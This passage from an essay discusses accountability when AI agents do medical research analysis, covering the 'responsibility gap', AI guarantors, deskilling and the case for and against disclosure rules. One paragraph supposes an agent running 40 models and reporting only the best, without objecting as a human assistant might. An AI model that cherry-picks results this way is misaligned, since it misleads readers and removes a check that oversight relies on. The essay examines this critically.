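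Neither kind of review normally covers the analysis code, so the lactate study could have a valid exemption, comply with every privacy rule and still omit the 600 patients.

### The responsibility gap

A doctor who is answerable for a paper may still not be fully to blame for its errors. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, argue that heavy reliance on agents can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is fully responsible for an error. Nobody can hold a machine accountable, because it lacks moral agency, and the people who used it may not be fully responsible if they had too little training, did not know its limits or could not verify its results.

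The second step is open to challenge. The doctor may not have understood the code, but knew that nobody had read it and chose to submit the paper anyway. Lack of skill does not excuse that choice. The argument is more convincing for a junior researcher whose department supplied the agent, described it as reliable and allowed no time for checks. Much of the blame then belongs to the department, yet journal rules address only the authors.

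Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor", one person who answers for the AI-assisted work. This would fill the gap in the lactate paper's author list only if the guarantor could read the code, had access to MIMIC-IV and had several days for the checks. Otherwise, the guarantor would take the blame for errors without being able to catch them.

Hosseini and colleagues also worry about where future guarantors will come from. Today's senior researchers learned by doing routine work by hand. If agents take over that work, the next generation may be unable to verify results, even though guidelines increasingly require researchers to do so. Someone who has never built a cohort may not think to count rows after a join. Hosseini and colleagues propose that scientists avoid fully automating some entry-level tasks, much as schools still teach handwriting. They acknowledge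 that the long-term effects are largely unknown and call for studies to measure them.

Whistleblowers inside laboratories have exposed some of the worst cases of research misconduct. If a doctor tells a human assistant to run 40 models and report the best one, the assistant may object or tell someone. If an AI agent does that job instead, there is one fewer person who could object or report it.

### The case against heavier rules

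Hosseini and colleagues concede that any ban on automating particular tasks would make research less productive, and they expect resistance for that reason. They also admit that it is hard to justify keeping a job for people when a machine does it better. They mention otto-SR, an agent for systematic reviews, whose developers claim that it did about twelve work-years of reviewing in two days. If that is even roughly right, a ban on automating such reviews would delay evidence that doctors need.

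A critic of heavier rules could add that human research does not meet the proposed standard either. Co-authors often don't read a statistician's code, and the Moorfields reference analysis also had flaws. A rule that required audits only for work done by agents would penalise authors who disclose that they used one. It would most burden doctors without a statistician, who may be unable to do a study without an agent.

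There is a similar debate about AI for patient care. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial medical devices. The proposal does not cover research agents, but the same approach would suit them.

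The objection that regulation is too burdensome is strong against bans and compulsory audits of every paper, but much weaker against rules that require the code, the number of patients after each filter and the number of analyses, because the software that runs the agent can record all of these in minutes. Rewriting the code independently takes days, so journals could reserve that check for studies that might change treatment. Some papers would then get less checking than they needed, because authors can't control who later cites their work. For the lactate paper, the patient counts alone would have been enough to reveal the faulty filter.
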